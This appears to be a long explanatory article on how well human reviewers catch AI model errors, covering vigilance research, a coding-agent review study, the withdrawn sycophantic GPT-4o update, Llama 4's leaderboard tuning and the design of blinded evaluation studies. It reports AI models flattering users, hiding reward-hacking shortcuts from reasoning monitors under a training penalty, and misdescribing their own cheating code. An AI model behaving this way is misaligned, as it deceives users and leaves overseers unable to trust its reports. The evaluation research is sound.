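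Experts also miss many targets under these conditions. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases into the normal work at a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Boredom may be one cause of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to attention drifting from the task.

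When a model makes fewer errors, each remaining error can therefore be harder to catch. Suppose the rates from the luggage game applied to a developer who reads 10,000 outputs. If 1% of them contain a fault, she catches 92 of the 100 faulty outputs and misses 8. If better training cuts the fault rate to 0.1%, only 10 outputs are faulty, but she catches about 3 of them and misses 7, almost as many as before.

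She would also overestimate the improvement. She catches faults at a rate of pd, the base rate times the detection probability. That rate has fallen 34-fold, from 0.92% to 0.027%, so she would think the model had improved more than three times as much as it had. The detection probability falls here even though the remaining errors are no subtler than before, whereas in the earlier example of training on approval it fell because they were subtler.

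The exact figures for luggage screening won't apply to text review. Twenty outputs are also too few for a reviewer to learn how rare faults are. She is more likely to get her sense of that from earlier versions of the model or from a recent rise in benchmark scores.

### Automation that usually works

People also watch a machine less closely once they are used to it. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested this with 24 people in a simple flight simulation. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. The researchers warned participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any malfunctions it missed.

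For one group, the software's reliability never changed. It corrected 87.5% of malfunctions for half of these people and 56.25% for the other half. For the second group, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After 40 minutes, the second group was detecting more than 80% of the malfunctions that the software missed, while the first group's detection rate stayed low. When the researchers turned the software off, the first group improved but did not catch up.

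People with the 87.5% software did no worse than people with the 56.25% software. In this experiment, their attention lapsed because the software behaved the same way all the time, not because it was good. A later paper, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, however, cites several studies in which highly reliable systems made complacency more likely, and one in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand. Parasuraman's later review with Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, finds complacency in experts as well as novices and reports that simple practice does not cure it.

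Attention seems to lapse only when people have other work to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported that, in a study of 40 people, attention to a set of gauges lapsed after about 20 minutes, but not when watching them was the only task. A developer who sets aside an hour to read outputs is in a better position than one who reads them while monitoring a training run.

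### Reviewing a coding agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs by itself. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several said they checked less once the AI had done well for a while, and one said a citation to a non-existent article had "snapped me out of it".

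The main experiment had 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python. Each had the agent write six short functions of the kind a gym might need, for example to total members' bills. Two were correct. Two had a blatant defect that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a silent defect and passed the checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent, and they moved on once the checks passed and they were satisfied. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

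Participants easily found the obvious defects, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones with a recorded outcome (39%). The rate varied greatly between tasks. In one, a program meant to merge overlapping classes also merged back-to-back classes, because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Only one of 12 people fixed that defect, while nine of 12 fixed a billing program that ignored refunds. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends as much on which defects the researchers chose as on how well people review.

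Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no difference to the share fixed.

### Where the reviews broke down

The researchers traced how far each participant got with each silent defect.

| How the review ended | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied checks | 6 |
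| Added only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Got a result that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Generic checks, such as rerunning the example from the task description or asking the agent to "check" its code, seldom helped. The billing program, for example, was supposed to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but it left out refunds too. It gave the right answer on the supplied example and on a test with a cancelled charge. To expose the fault, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund for the same member and notice that the balance was not zero.

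In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced a result that would have shown the fault, although the faulty code was on the screen throughout. Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 cases where they produced such a result, and in two of the 36 where they did not. Some of that difference arises because people who already suspect the refunds will test them. Still, only five participants had such a result in front of them and misread it, so the deference to fluent answers described in the previous section can explain only part of the problem.

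The defects were artificial and the programs were short, but it is common for code to pass the available tests and still be wrong. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to software in stages, compares the agents' own tests with hidden ones. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 52.7% passed the hidden tests. Some of Dissanayake's participants asked the agent to write their tests, so the agent whose work they were reviewing also chose what to test for.

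After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had done. Participants had fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in that first round, and they fixed 18 of 35 in the second. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds (about 92% and 91%), but recognised defects far more often in the second. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap in the questions. Practice may also have contributed. A developer doing a spot check gets neither this kind of report nor the kind of feedback given on Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

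### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and her colleagues suggest that a visible failure renews people's attention and that a single success can dull it again.

That would be a problem for spot checks, where most outputs look fine, but the evidence is limited. The 50% figure comes from 12 people and the 9% figure from six. The two groups also had different silent defects, although the gap remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. They call the result suggestive.

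Participants fixed about 40% of silent defects overall, whether these came before or after the blatant one in the same round. If a failure sharpened attention and the effect then wore off, the rate should have returned to about 40%, not dropped to 9%. Perhaps recovering from a failure reassures people more than never having had one, but with six participants, chance is at least as good an explanation for the drop.

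### Confidence and time

Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had found the defect. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they gave a 4 or a 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not, and it hardly changed in the second round, even though they had just seen their results.

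This is what one would expect if people base their confidence on the checks they have run. A clean result from a check that could not have exposed the fault feels just like one from a check that could have, and people don't notice the absence of a test that nobody thought of. When a developer says that she read the outputs and is confident in them, a colleague learns that she found no fault, but not whether she would have found one if it had been there.

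Asking a reviewer how thoroughly she checked is a little more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost a point higher on the task where they fixed the defect. The ratings can be compared only within one person, because some people rate everything they do highly. Participants gave the ratings at the end of each task, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

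Time spent differed more clearly between the two outcomes. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra five minutes must be a result of finding the defect, since participants then had to repair and retest the program.

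The tasks that took longest did not have the best results either. People spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the program that merged classes, which almost nobody fixed, and 6.1 minutes on the billing program, which most people fixed. A long review is therefore only weak evidence that a spot check was sound, although a very short one is good evidence that it was inadequate. A colleague would learn more from a list of the inputs the reviewer tried than from the length of the review, because the list would show whether she had ever entered a refund.

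## What developers' own reviews caught and missed

In the experiments on belief and attention, the researchers usually knew which outputs were faulty, but a developer reviewing a new model has to find out whether anything is wrong and then decide whether it is serious enough to delay the release. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 describes such a review in unusual detail. Spot checks found a sign of trouble that the other tests missed, but it was not clear enough to stop the launch.

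### Rewarding the thumbs-up

OpenAI's update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, stored memories about users and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The new model flattered users, and it also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

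OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, guesses that the company trained a separate reward model to predict users' thumbs and that this model proved too easy to exploit. Users give a thumb to a single answer rather than comparing two, and only some bother to click. Lambert finds it obvious why people click thumbs-down, but has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up.

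He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks that sycophancy probably results when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer. Someone who has just described her business plan has more reason to want it praised than a stranger comparing two replies to her does. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt, and so do the verdicts in most spot checks, because the developer types something in and judges the reply. If Schulman is right, a team could catch more flattery in its spot checks by having people read each other's conversations.

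### What each stage of the review reported

| Review | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scoring on fixed sets of questions | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including for behaviour |
| Spot checks by expert testers | How the model feels in use | Some concern about tone and style; some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |
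| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Nothing that blocked the launch |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |

None of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and some researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy either.

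The A/B test was only partly independent support for the update, because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just rewarded the model for earning. A rise in those ratings would have shown that the training had worked, whether or not the answers had improved.

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to withhold the update. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users, and now calls this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automatic evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

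That is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI's account does not mention how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates are bad, and that testers call eight of the bad ones and 27 of the good ones "slightly off". Only 8 of the 35 updates they flagged (23%) would be bad. A company that withheld all 35 would lose 27 good updates to stop eight bad ones. This might still be worth it, but it is understandable that OpenAI gave several favourable numbers more weight than a vague complaint.

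A specific complaint would have been much harder to dismiss than "slightly off," because colleagues could have tested it. If a tester reports that the model praised an obviously bad business plan, then in an afternoon her colleagues can send twenty bad plans to both the old and the new model and count how often each one praises them.

OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday it had concluded from early use that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. A weekend of ordinary use had exposed a problem that the review before launch missed. ChatGPT's users had far more conversations with the model than the testers could, and of a different kind. OpenAI admits that it had not paid much attention to how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

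Lambert suggests another reason people inside the leading AI companies might overlook such behaviour. Many of them use carefully written prompts or special versions of a model, so they don't see what the average user sees. Memory makes this worse, because ChatGPT's behaviour can depend on what it has stored about each user. To test that, OpenAI would need a large set of invented users, and Lambert doubts that any set could cover normal use.

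After the episode, OpenAI promised to give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in its final decisions. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It was adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models early and give direct feedback. Written comments could help where thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not, because those ratings don't record what was wrong.

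Giving spot checks more weight helps only if the testers notice a problem. In this case some of them did, and the fault was obvious enough that the public noticed it within days. The episode is therefore good evidence that companies can undervalue informal reading, but it offers little evidence about wrong answers that seem right to the reader.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they give a final answer. A reviewer who reads it may find the model saying that it will take a shortcut, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally made this review less reliable. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning, so the model could reduce the penalty by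 taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change.

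Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. If the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start of training would become 126 by the end. Of the original 100, 89 would be mentioned in the reasoning, compared with 80 of the 126. A reader who found every mention would report that shortcuts had fallen by 10%, and one who counted only telltale words would report a 61% fall.

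Reading more of the reasoning would have made either reader more confident in the wrong trend. They would have had to examine the solutions to see the real trend. Google cites this run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This was one small run, and the penalty did not involve human approval. But the run shows how quickly a useful source of evidence can deteriorate once training acts on it. At the end, the reasoning still mentioned almost two thirds of the shortcuts, so a reviewer could have kept using it to find individual cases, but not to judge whether shortcuts were becoming rarer.

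A model's description of its own work can mislead a reviewer. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks designed to tempt a model into cheating. An automatic grader marked about 10% of the attempts as cheating, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. peralice skimmed the marked attempts and, relying on the model's descriptions of them, thought the grader had bugs. A closer look showed that the grader was right. The numbers in the model's descriptions differed slightly from those in its code, and the differences changed what the solutions did.

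peralice calls the work very tentative, and it took only a couple of days. Still, it is a useful counterexample to the lesson that many people drew from GPT-4o. Here the automatic result was correct and the informal impression was wrong, so anyone who had let the impression overrule the grader would have recorded the model as more honest than it was.

### Llama 4 and the public vote

Chatbot Arena, the public website whose votes Wen and colleagues used to train one of their reward models, avoids two weaknesses of a developer's spot check. It collects a very large number of votes, and the voters don't know which models they are judging. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the site reveals the names only after the vote, and visitors with no preference can vote for a tie or "both are bad".

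The site turns these votes into ratings with essentially the same formula that developers use to fit a reward model, scaled so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a rating of 1417, which put it in second place. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* first reported this as Maverick's rank and then added a correction. The rating belonged to what Meta's announcement called "an experimental chat version", not to the model it released.

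Testers had noticed that the public model performed differently from the one on the leaderboard, even with Meta's recommended instructions. The leaderboard's operators then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, they wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". That version's answers were consistently longer, had more formatting and often contained emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The standard version came 32nd when the operators added it to the leaderboard.

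Meta had also tested 27 private versions on the site before the release. Trying many versions and reporting the best one inflates a score even if nobody tunes anything. If 27 equally good versions each received a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. The same thing happens when a developer repeats a spot check until a batch looks clean.

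The published comparisons are good evidence about the style of the experimental model. They are much weaker evidence about correctness, because they record which answer a visitor preferred and contain no gold labels. One can try to separate the two statistically. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, explain the method, which adds a term to the rating formula:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + s))

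Here r is a model's rating, and s is the advantage that answer A gets from differences in features such as length and bold text. The ratings then measure how well the models do after allowing for style. With such an adjustment, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth.

Tone also affects Arena ratings. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to sort answers into five tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 100 rating points. When Arena adjusted for tone and emoji as well as layout, the experimental Maverick fell and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Arena had earlier found that length had a larger effect than any other feature of style.

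The adjustment may remove real differences in quality along with bias, since a longer answer may be more complete and a friendly one may also be better. Zilinskas and colleagues examined about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. After allowing for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, they found that a typical difference in the use of bold text still went with 11% higher odds of winning, which turns an even contest into one of 52.6% to 47.4%. Small advantages like this can change a ranking a great deal when models are close together, and the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. But when the researchers compared the rankings with outside benchmarks, they found no evidence that the adjusted one was a better measure of capability.

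Surge AI, a company that supplies human-written data and ratings to AI developers, reviewed 500 of the leaderboard's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the voter preferred an answer with the false claim that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area. In another, the voter preferred an answer that misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz* over one that placed it correctly.

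Surge AI sells an alternative to volunteer voting, so it has an interest in this result. When an auditor disagrees with a vote, the voter may still be right, because the person who wrote the prompt may know better which answer was useful. The two examples show that voters sometimes reward a plain mistake, but not how often, and Surge AI does not present them as votes on Llama 4. So it is unclear how many of the experimental Maverick's wins came from wrong answers that looked good.

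The standard version's 32nd place is also an imperfect measure of its quality. The Decoder points out that some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic, and that score differences were often marginal. The episode does show that a developer can gain many places in a large, blinded vote by training for what voters like. Blinding removes the effect of a model's reputation but not the effect of voters' preference for long, cheerful answers.

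### The case for informal reading

Lambert makes the best argument for informal reading in his article on the GPT-4o episode. He estimates that OpenAI checked on the order of hundreds of signals before the release. He argues that with so many numbers, it is easy to assume they cover everything important and to discount whatever they leave out. Researchers are especially prone to this because so much of their work is improving benchmark scores. He thinks RLHF needs "a qualitative eye" and quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." Bezos explained that the data are usually accurate but measure the wrong thing.

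The argument is strong because a formal test covers only what its designers thought of, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. A person reading a conversation can notice something that nobody has named yet. Once that person describes it, others can build a test to measure how common it is. OpenAI did this too late, adding its sycophancy tests only after the public had described the problem. People also discovered the Llama 4 discrepancy by using the released model and finding it worse than its rank suggested.

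Lambert writes that relying on impressions "feels risky", and that a tester trying to work out what is wrong with an odd model can talk herself into either verdict. He wonders whether the withdrawn GPT-4o was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate. If so, a tester who mostly asked for help with code could honestly have preferred it.

His argument works best for tone and character, where readers can feel that something is wrong before they can say what. It is weaker for errors of fact. The voters who preferred the answer about cake pans presumably noticed nothing wrong, and peralice's first impression favoured the model. Bezos's rule would have given the wrong result in that case. A better rule is to treat any conflict between impressions and scores as a reason to examine both, starting with the outputs where they disagree.

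Users' complaints can still conflict with a model's scores. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) covers complaints that appeared a day after Google announced Gemini 4 with impressive scores. Such general complaints can't show whether the scores or the users are wrong. A list of tasks the model failed would be more useful, because Google could rerun them and compare the results with the previous model's.

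### Problems that never reached the record

All of these cases became public because somebody noticed a problem. ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery, Google found the effect of its penalty, and people who tried Llama 4 could compare its performance with its rank. Some faults give users much less reason to complain. Someone who asks for a sum may never learn that the model used a web browser as a calculator while appearing to run a search. If every review before launch misses such a fault and nobody complains afterwards, it leaves no record.

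Companies also have little reason to write about problems that testers caught early in spot checks and colleagues fixed, or about false alarms that delayed a good model. Published cases can therefore show how a review fails, but not how often reviews fail or whether spot checks do better than other tests.

A developer with complete internal records could try to estimate how many faults everyone missed, using a method biologists use to count animals. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are already marked. Suppose expert testers find 10 faults in a model and users later find 12, six of which the experts had also found. The users found six of the experts' 10 faults, or 60%. If their 12 faults are also 60% of all the faults, there are 20 in total. The two groups together have found 16, so four remain.

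This works only if all faults are about equally easy to find and the two groups search independently. Training on approval makes both assumptions doubtful, because it tends to leave errors that both testers and users accept. If the model had another 40 faults that neither group could recognise, both groups would report the same faults as before, and the estimate would still be 20.

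## Blinded controlled studies with human evaluators

To measure how many errors her reviewers accept, a developer needs to know which outputs are wrong. In a controlled study, she collects tasks with known answers and has the old and new models attempt them. Reviewers judge the outputs without knowing which model wrote them, and she records how often they approve right and wrong ones. This takes far more work than a spot check, but it can show whether the new model is better or only more convincing.

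### Building the study

Suppose a developer has just finished a round of RLHF on a model that answers questions about tenancy law, such as how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent. The developer wants to know whether the training helped.

She draws 400 questions at random from those that users have asked, because questions she made up would cover only the subjects that occurred to her. Two housing lawyers work out the correct answer to each, with no time limit, and their answers become the gold labels. They should answer before seeing what the models wrote, since a fluent wrong answer could influence them too. Without gold labels, the developer could count approvals but not tell which ones were mistakes.

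Both models then answer all 400 questions, so that neither does better only because its questions were easier. The developer keeps each model's first answer to each question, because if she picked the best of several, the results would depend partly on her judgement.

Forty housing advisers judge the resulting 800 answers. Each gets 20, ten from each model, and a random draw decides which answers they judge and in which order. If the advisers could choose, the most experienced might take the newer model's answers, and a difference between advisers would look like a difference between models. The random order spreads the effects of fatigue evenly over both models. No adviser sees the same question twice, because someone who has already checked the old model's answer knows more about the question when she reads the new model's answer.

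The answers carry no model names, so an adviser who expects the new model to be better can't favor it. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning medical trials, lists data analysts and the writers of the final paper among the people researchers can blind. The developer can likewise blind the analysis by having a colleague label the models "1" and "2" until it is finished.

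Blinding can fail even when the models' names are hidden, for example if the advisers know that the new model writes longer answers. *Study Protocol*, the plan for a medical trial of a capsule for slipped discs, checks for this by having assessors guess at the end which treatment each patient received and comparing their success rate with the 50% expected by chance. The developer can likewise ask her advisers to guess which model wrote each answer. But she shouldn't have all the answers rewritten in one style to hide which model wrote them, because the style may be what makes the wrong answers convincing.

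Each adviser has ten minutes per answer. Without a fixed time, approved errors might rise only because people hurried. The limit should match the kind of review the developer wants to study, since she would learn little about quick reads from advisers who had an hour each.

The developer pays a bonus for each correct verdict, because a flat fee per answer rewards skimming. This works best with a fairly even mix of right and wrong answers. If 90% were right, an evaluator who approved everything unread would collect 90% of the bonuses. The developer also records how long people spend, which sources they open and why they reached each verdict, so that she can check whether they tried equally hard with both models. Wen and colleagues also had each evaluator practise on ten items first, and disabled copying in the programming task so that nobody could paste a program into ChatGPT and ask for a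 verdict.

Finally, before collecting any verdicts, the developer writes down which rates she will compare, how many answers she will collect and on what grounds she will exclude an adviser. Otherwise she could split the results by topic afterwards and report the topic where the new model did best. Even if the training had changed nothing, there would be a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) that at least one of five independent comparisons would look significant at the 5% level. Fixing the number of answers also prevents her from stopping when the results happen to look good.

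### Two new models with the same approval rate

Suppose the developer has trained two new versions, X and Y, and gets these invented results.

| | Old model | Version X | Version Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Answers that advisers approve | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong answers approved (false positives) | 30% | 30% | 48% |
| Right answers rejected (false negatives) | 20% | 20% | 8% |
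| Verdicts that are mistaken | 25% | 22% | 28% |

Approval rises by 15 points for both versions. X's approval rises because it is right more often, while Y is no more accurate than the old model. Reporting only approval would make them look equally good. The share of mistaken verdicts isn't a much better summary, because Y's is only three points above the old model's. Y's false positives have risen sharply, but a fall in its false negatives largely offsets the increase.

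False positives and false negatives together help to explain why approval rose. With Y, advisers accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so much of the rise comes from their being more willing to approve whatever the model writes. The gap between the share of right answers they approve and the share of wrong ones has narrowed only slightly, from 50 points to 44. If false positives had risen as much but false negatives had stayed at 20%, the gap would have fallen to 32 points, which would suggest that wrong answers in particular had become harder to recognise.

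The remedy also differs. Clearer writing helps when it leads advisers to accept more correct answers, so the developer may want to keep it while making wrong answers easier to check, for instance by having the model cite the clause it relies on.

### How many wrong answers the study needs

A study can be well designed and still too small. Statisticians call the chance that a study will detect a real effect its power, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. To detect a change in the false positive rate from f₁ to f₂ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of wrong answers needed from each model is about

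n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₂ − f₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much the two rates vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the effect. For the rise that Wen and colleagues measured on programs, from 29.6% to 47.9%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.208 + 0.250) / 0.183² ≈ 107

This assumes the verdicts are independent. The table shows what happens with other numbers of wrong answers if the true rise is 18.3 points.

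| Wrong answers per model | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 points | 14% |
| 50 | 10 points | 48% |
| 100 | 7 points | 77% |
| 107 | 7 points | 80% |
| 200 | 5 points | 97% |

If half of each model's outputs were wrong, a spot check of twenty per model would contain ten wrong answers from each. With so few, the standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is larger than the true rise in how often the reviewer approves wrong answers. About one time in four, the reviewer would approve no more of the new model's wrong answers than of the old one's, and the training would look harmless. A difference would have to reach about 42 points to be significant, so if a study this small did detect the rise, its estimate would be more than twice the true size.

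The number of wrong answers needed grows quickly as the effect shrinks. Detecting a rise half as large, from 29.6% to about 38.8%, would take about 417 wrong answers per model. Wrong answers are also harder to collect from a more accurate model. Collecting 107 takes about 214 answers from a model that is wrong half the time, but about 2,140 from one that is wrong 5% of the time. The developer can save her advisers' time by using the gold labels to choose questions, as Wen and colleagues did, and then weighting the results to reflect the original sample.

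Many published studies of computer-written text are too small by this standard. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined the most common design at one large conference, in which three people rate 100 items. With typical variation between ratings, this design could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For summaries, *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that 100 samples gave a power of only about 0.20 to detect a difference of one or two points between two systems, and 500 samples gave about 0.50. If a study this small finds no difference between two models, that is therefore only weak evidence that they are equally good.

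### Why many verdicts from one person count for less

The figure of 107 treats each verdict as new evidence, but two verdicts from the same adviser tend to resemble each other. A trusting adviser approves many wrong answers and a suspicious one few, so ten verdicts from one person reveal less about advisers in general than one verdict from each of ten people. The correction is the one that Kohli used for panels of AI judges. Here it multiplies the required number by

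1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of relevant verdicts per person and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts by the same person. If different advisers judge each model, with ten wrong answers per adviser and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9 and the study needs about 203 wrong answers per model.

As with those panels, the number of people limits how many independent verdicts the study can yield. At a correlation of 0.1, ten advisers can never count as more than 100 independent verdicts (10 / 0.1), short of the required 107. Reaching 107 requires more people or a different design. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) simulated studies with 100 documents and three judgements per summary, and statistical power changed as the number of people sharing the work varied from 3 to 75, even though the number of judgements stayed the same.

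The tenancy study is large enough by this measure. If both models get the same 150 questions wrong, each adviser judges about four of those answers from each model, so the factor is 1.3 and the requirement is about 139. The study is also more precise than the formula implies, because every adviser judges both models. A trusting adviser raises both false positive rates, and much of her influence disappears when the developer subtracts one rate from the other.

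A similar overlap arises when several people judge the same answer, because an unusually convincing answer may fool them all. The two papers give different advice about this, but they start from different constraints. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* recommends more raters per item, while *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* advises against collecting several judgements of the same summary. When scarce gold labels limit the number of questions, extra raters still add some information. But if the total number of verdicts is fixed, each verdict adds more when it covers a new answer.

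### Unblinded assessors in medical trials

Researchers have measured the effect of blinding most carefully in medicine. In some trials, two assessors judge the same outcome, such as whether a wound has healed, but only one knows which treatment the patient received. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 such trials with a total of 4,391 patients. In 15 of the trials, the unblinded assessors rated the new treatment more favourably than the blinded assessors did.

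On average, unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36%. The odds ratio compares the odds of failure with and without the new treatment, so a smaller number means a more effective treatment. Suppose that half of the untreated patients fail to recover, compared with 44% of the treated ones. An exaggeration of 36% would make the 44% look like 33%, so a small benefit would appear large. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range from 4% to 57%.

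Misjudging a few patients was enough to produce this result. In the typical trial, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients, and changing the verdict on about 3% would have removed the bias. Unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than blinded ones in both groups, but the gap was 35% among patients who had the new treatment and 18% among the others. Two developers who compare their verdicts and agree on most outputs could therefore still be biased, since 3% of a set of 400 answers is only 12.

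Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013) found, in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, that unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects by 68% when they used a scale instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The estimate comes from 16 trials with 2,854 patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 230%. In three trials of wrinkle treatments, the unblinded assessor was the investigator who had treated the patient. A developer who rates a model she has just trained is in a similar position.

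Studies that compare separate trials have found less bias. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2020) compared trials that had blinded assessors with trials of the same treatments that did not. Across 46 groups of trials with subjective outcomes, it found no average difference (a ratio of 1.01, where a value below 1 would mean that unblinded trials exaggerate the effect). An earlier review, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, found clear bias when two assessors judged the same patients, but almost none when researchers compared separate trials.

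Comparing blinded and unblinded assessors of the same patients is a better test than comparing separate trials, which can differ in many ways besides blinding. But all 21 trials in the 2012 review had possible complications, such as a blinded assessor working from photographs while the unblinded one saw the patient. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled three reviews of this kind and estimated the exaggeration at about 14%. They rated the evidence as moderately certain and considered the overall effect of blinding modest.

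Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding, and the case for it is stronger with language models. A medical trial may need dummy pills or sham operations, whereas the tenancy study needs only a short program that removes the names and shuffles the answers. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* also warns that no analysis can reliably remove the bias that a lack of blinding introduces. We can't predict from these medical figures how much a model's name would sway an adviser, but even a small bias in favour of the new model could matter when two versions are close.

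### Seeded errors

The organiser of a review can estimate how well the reviewers detect faults even when most of the items have no gold labels. She plants faults, called seeded errors, in known places and counts how many the reviewers catch.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this method to test whether experts notice an AI judge's mistakes. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 educational videos on their own, rating ten qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Then they saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points higher or lower on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them that some errors were planted.

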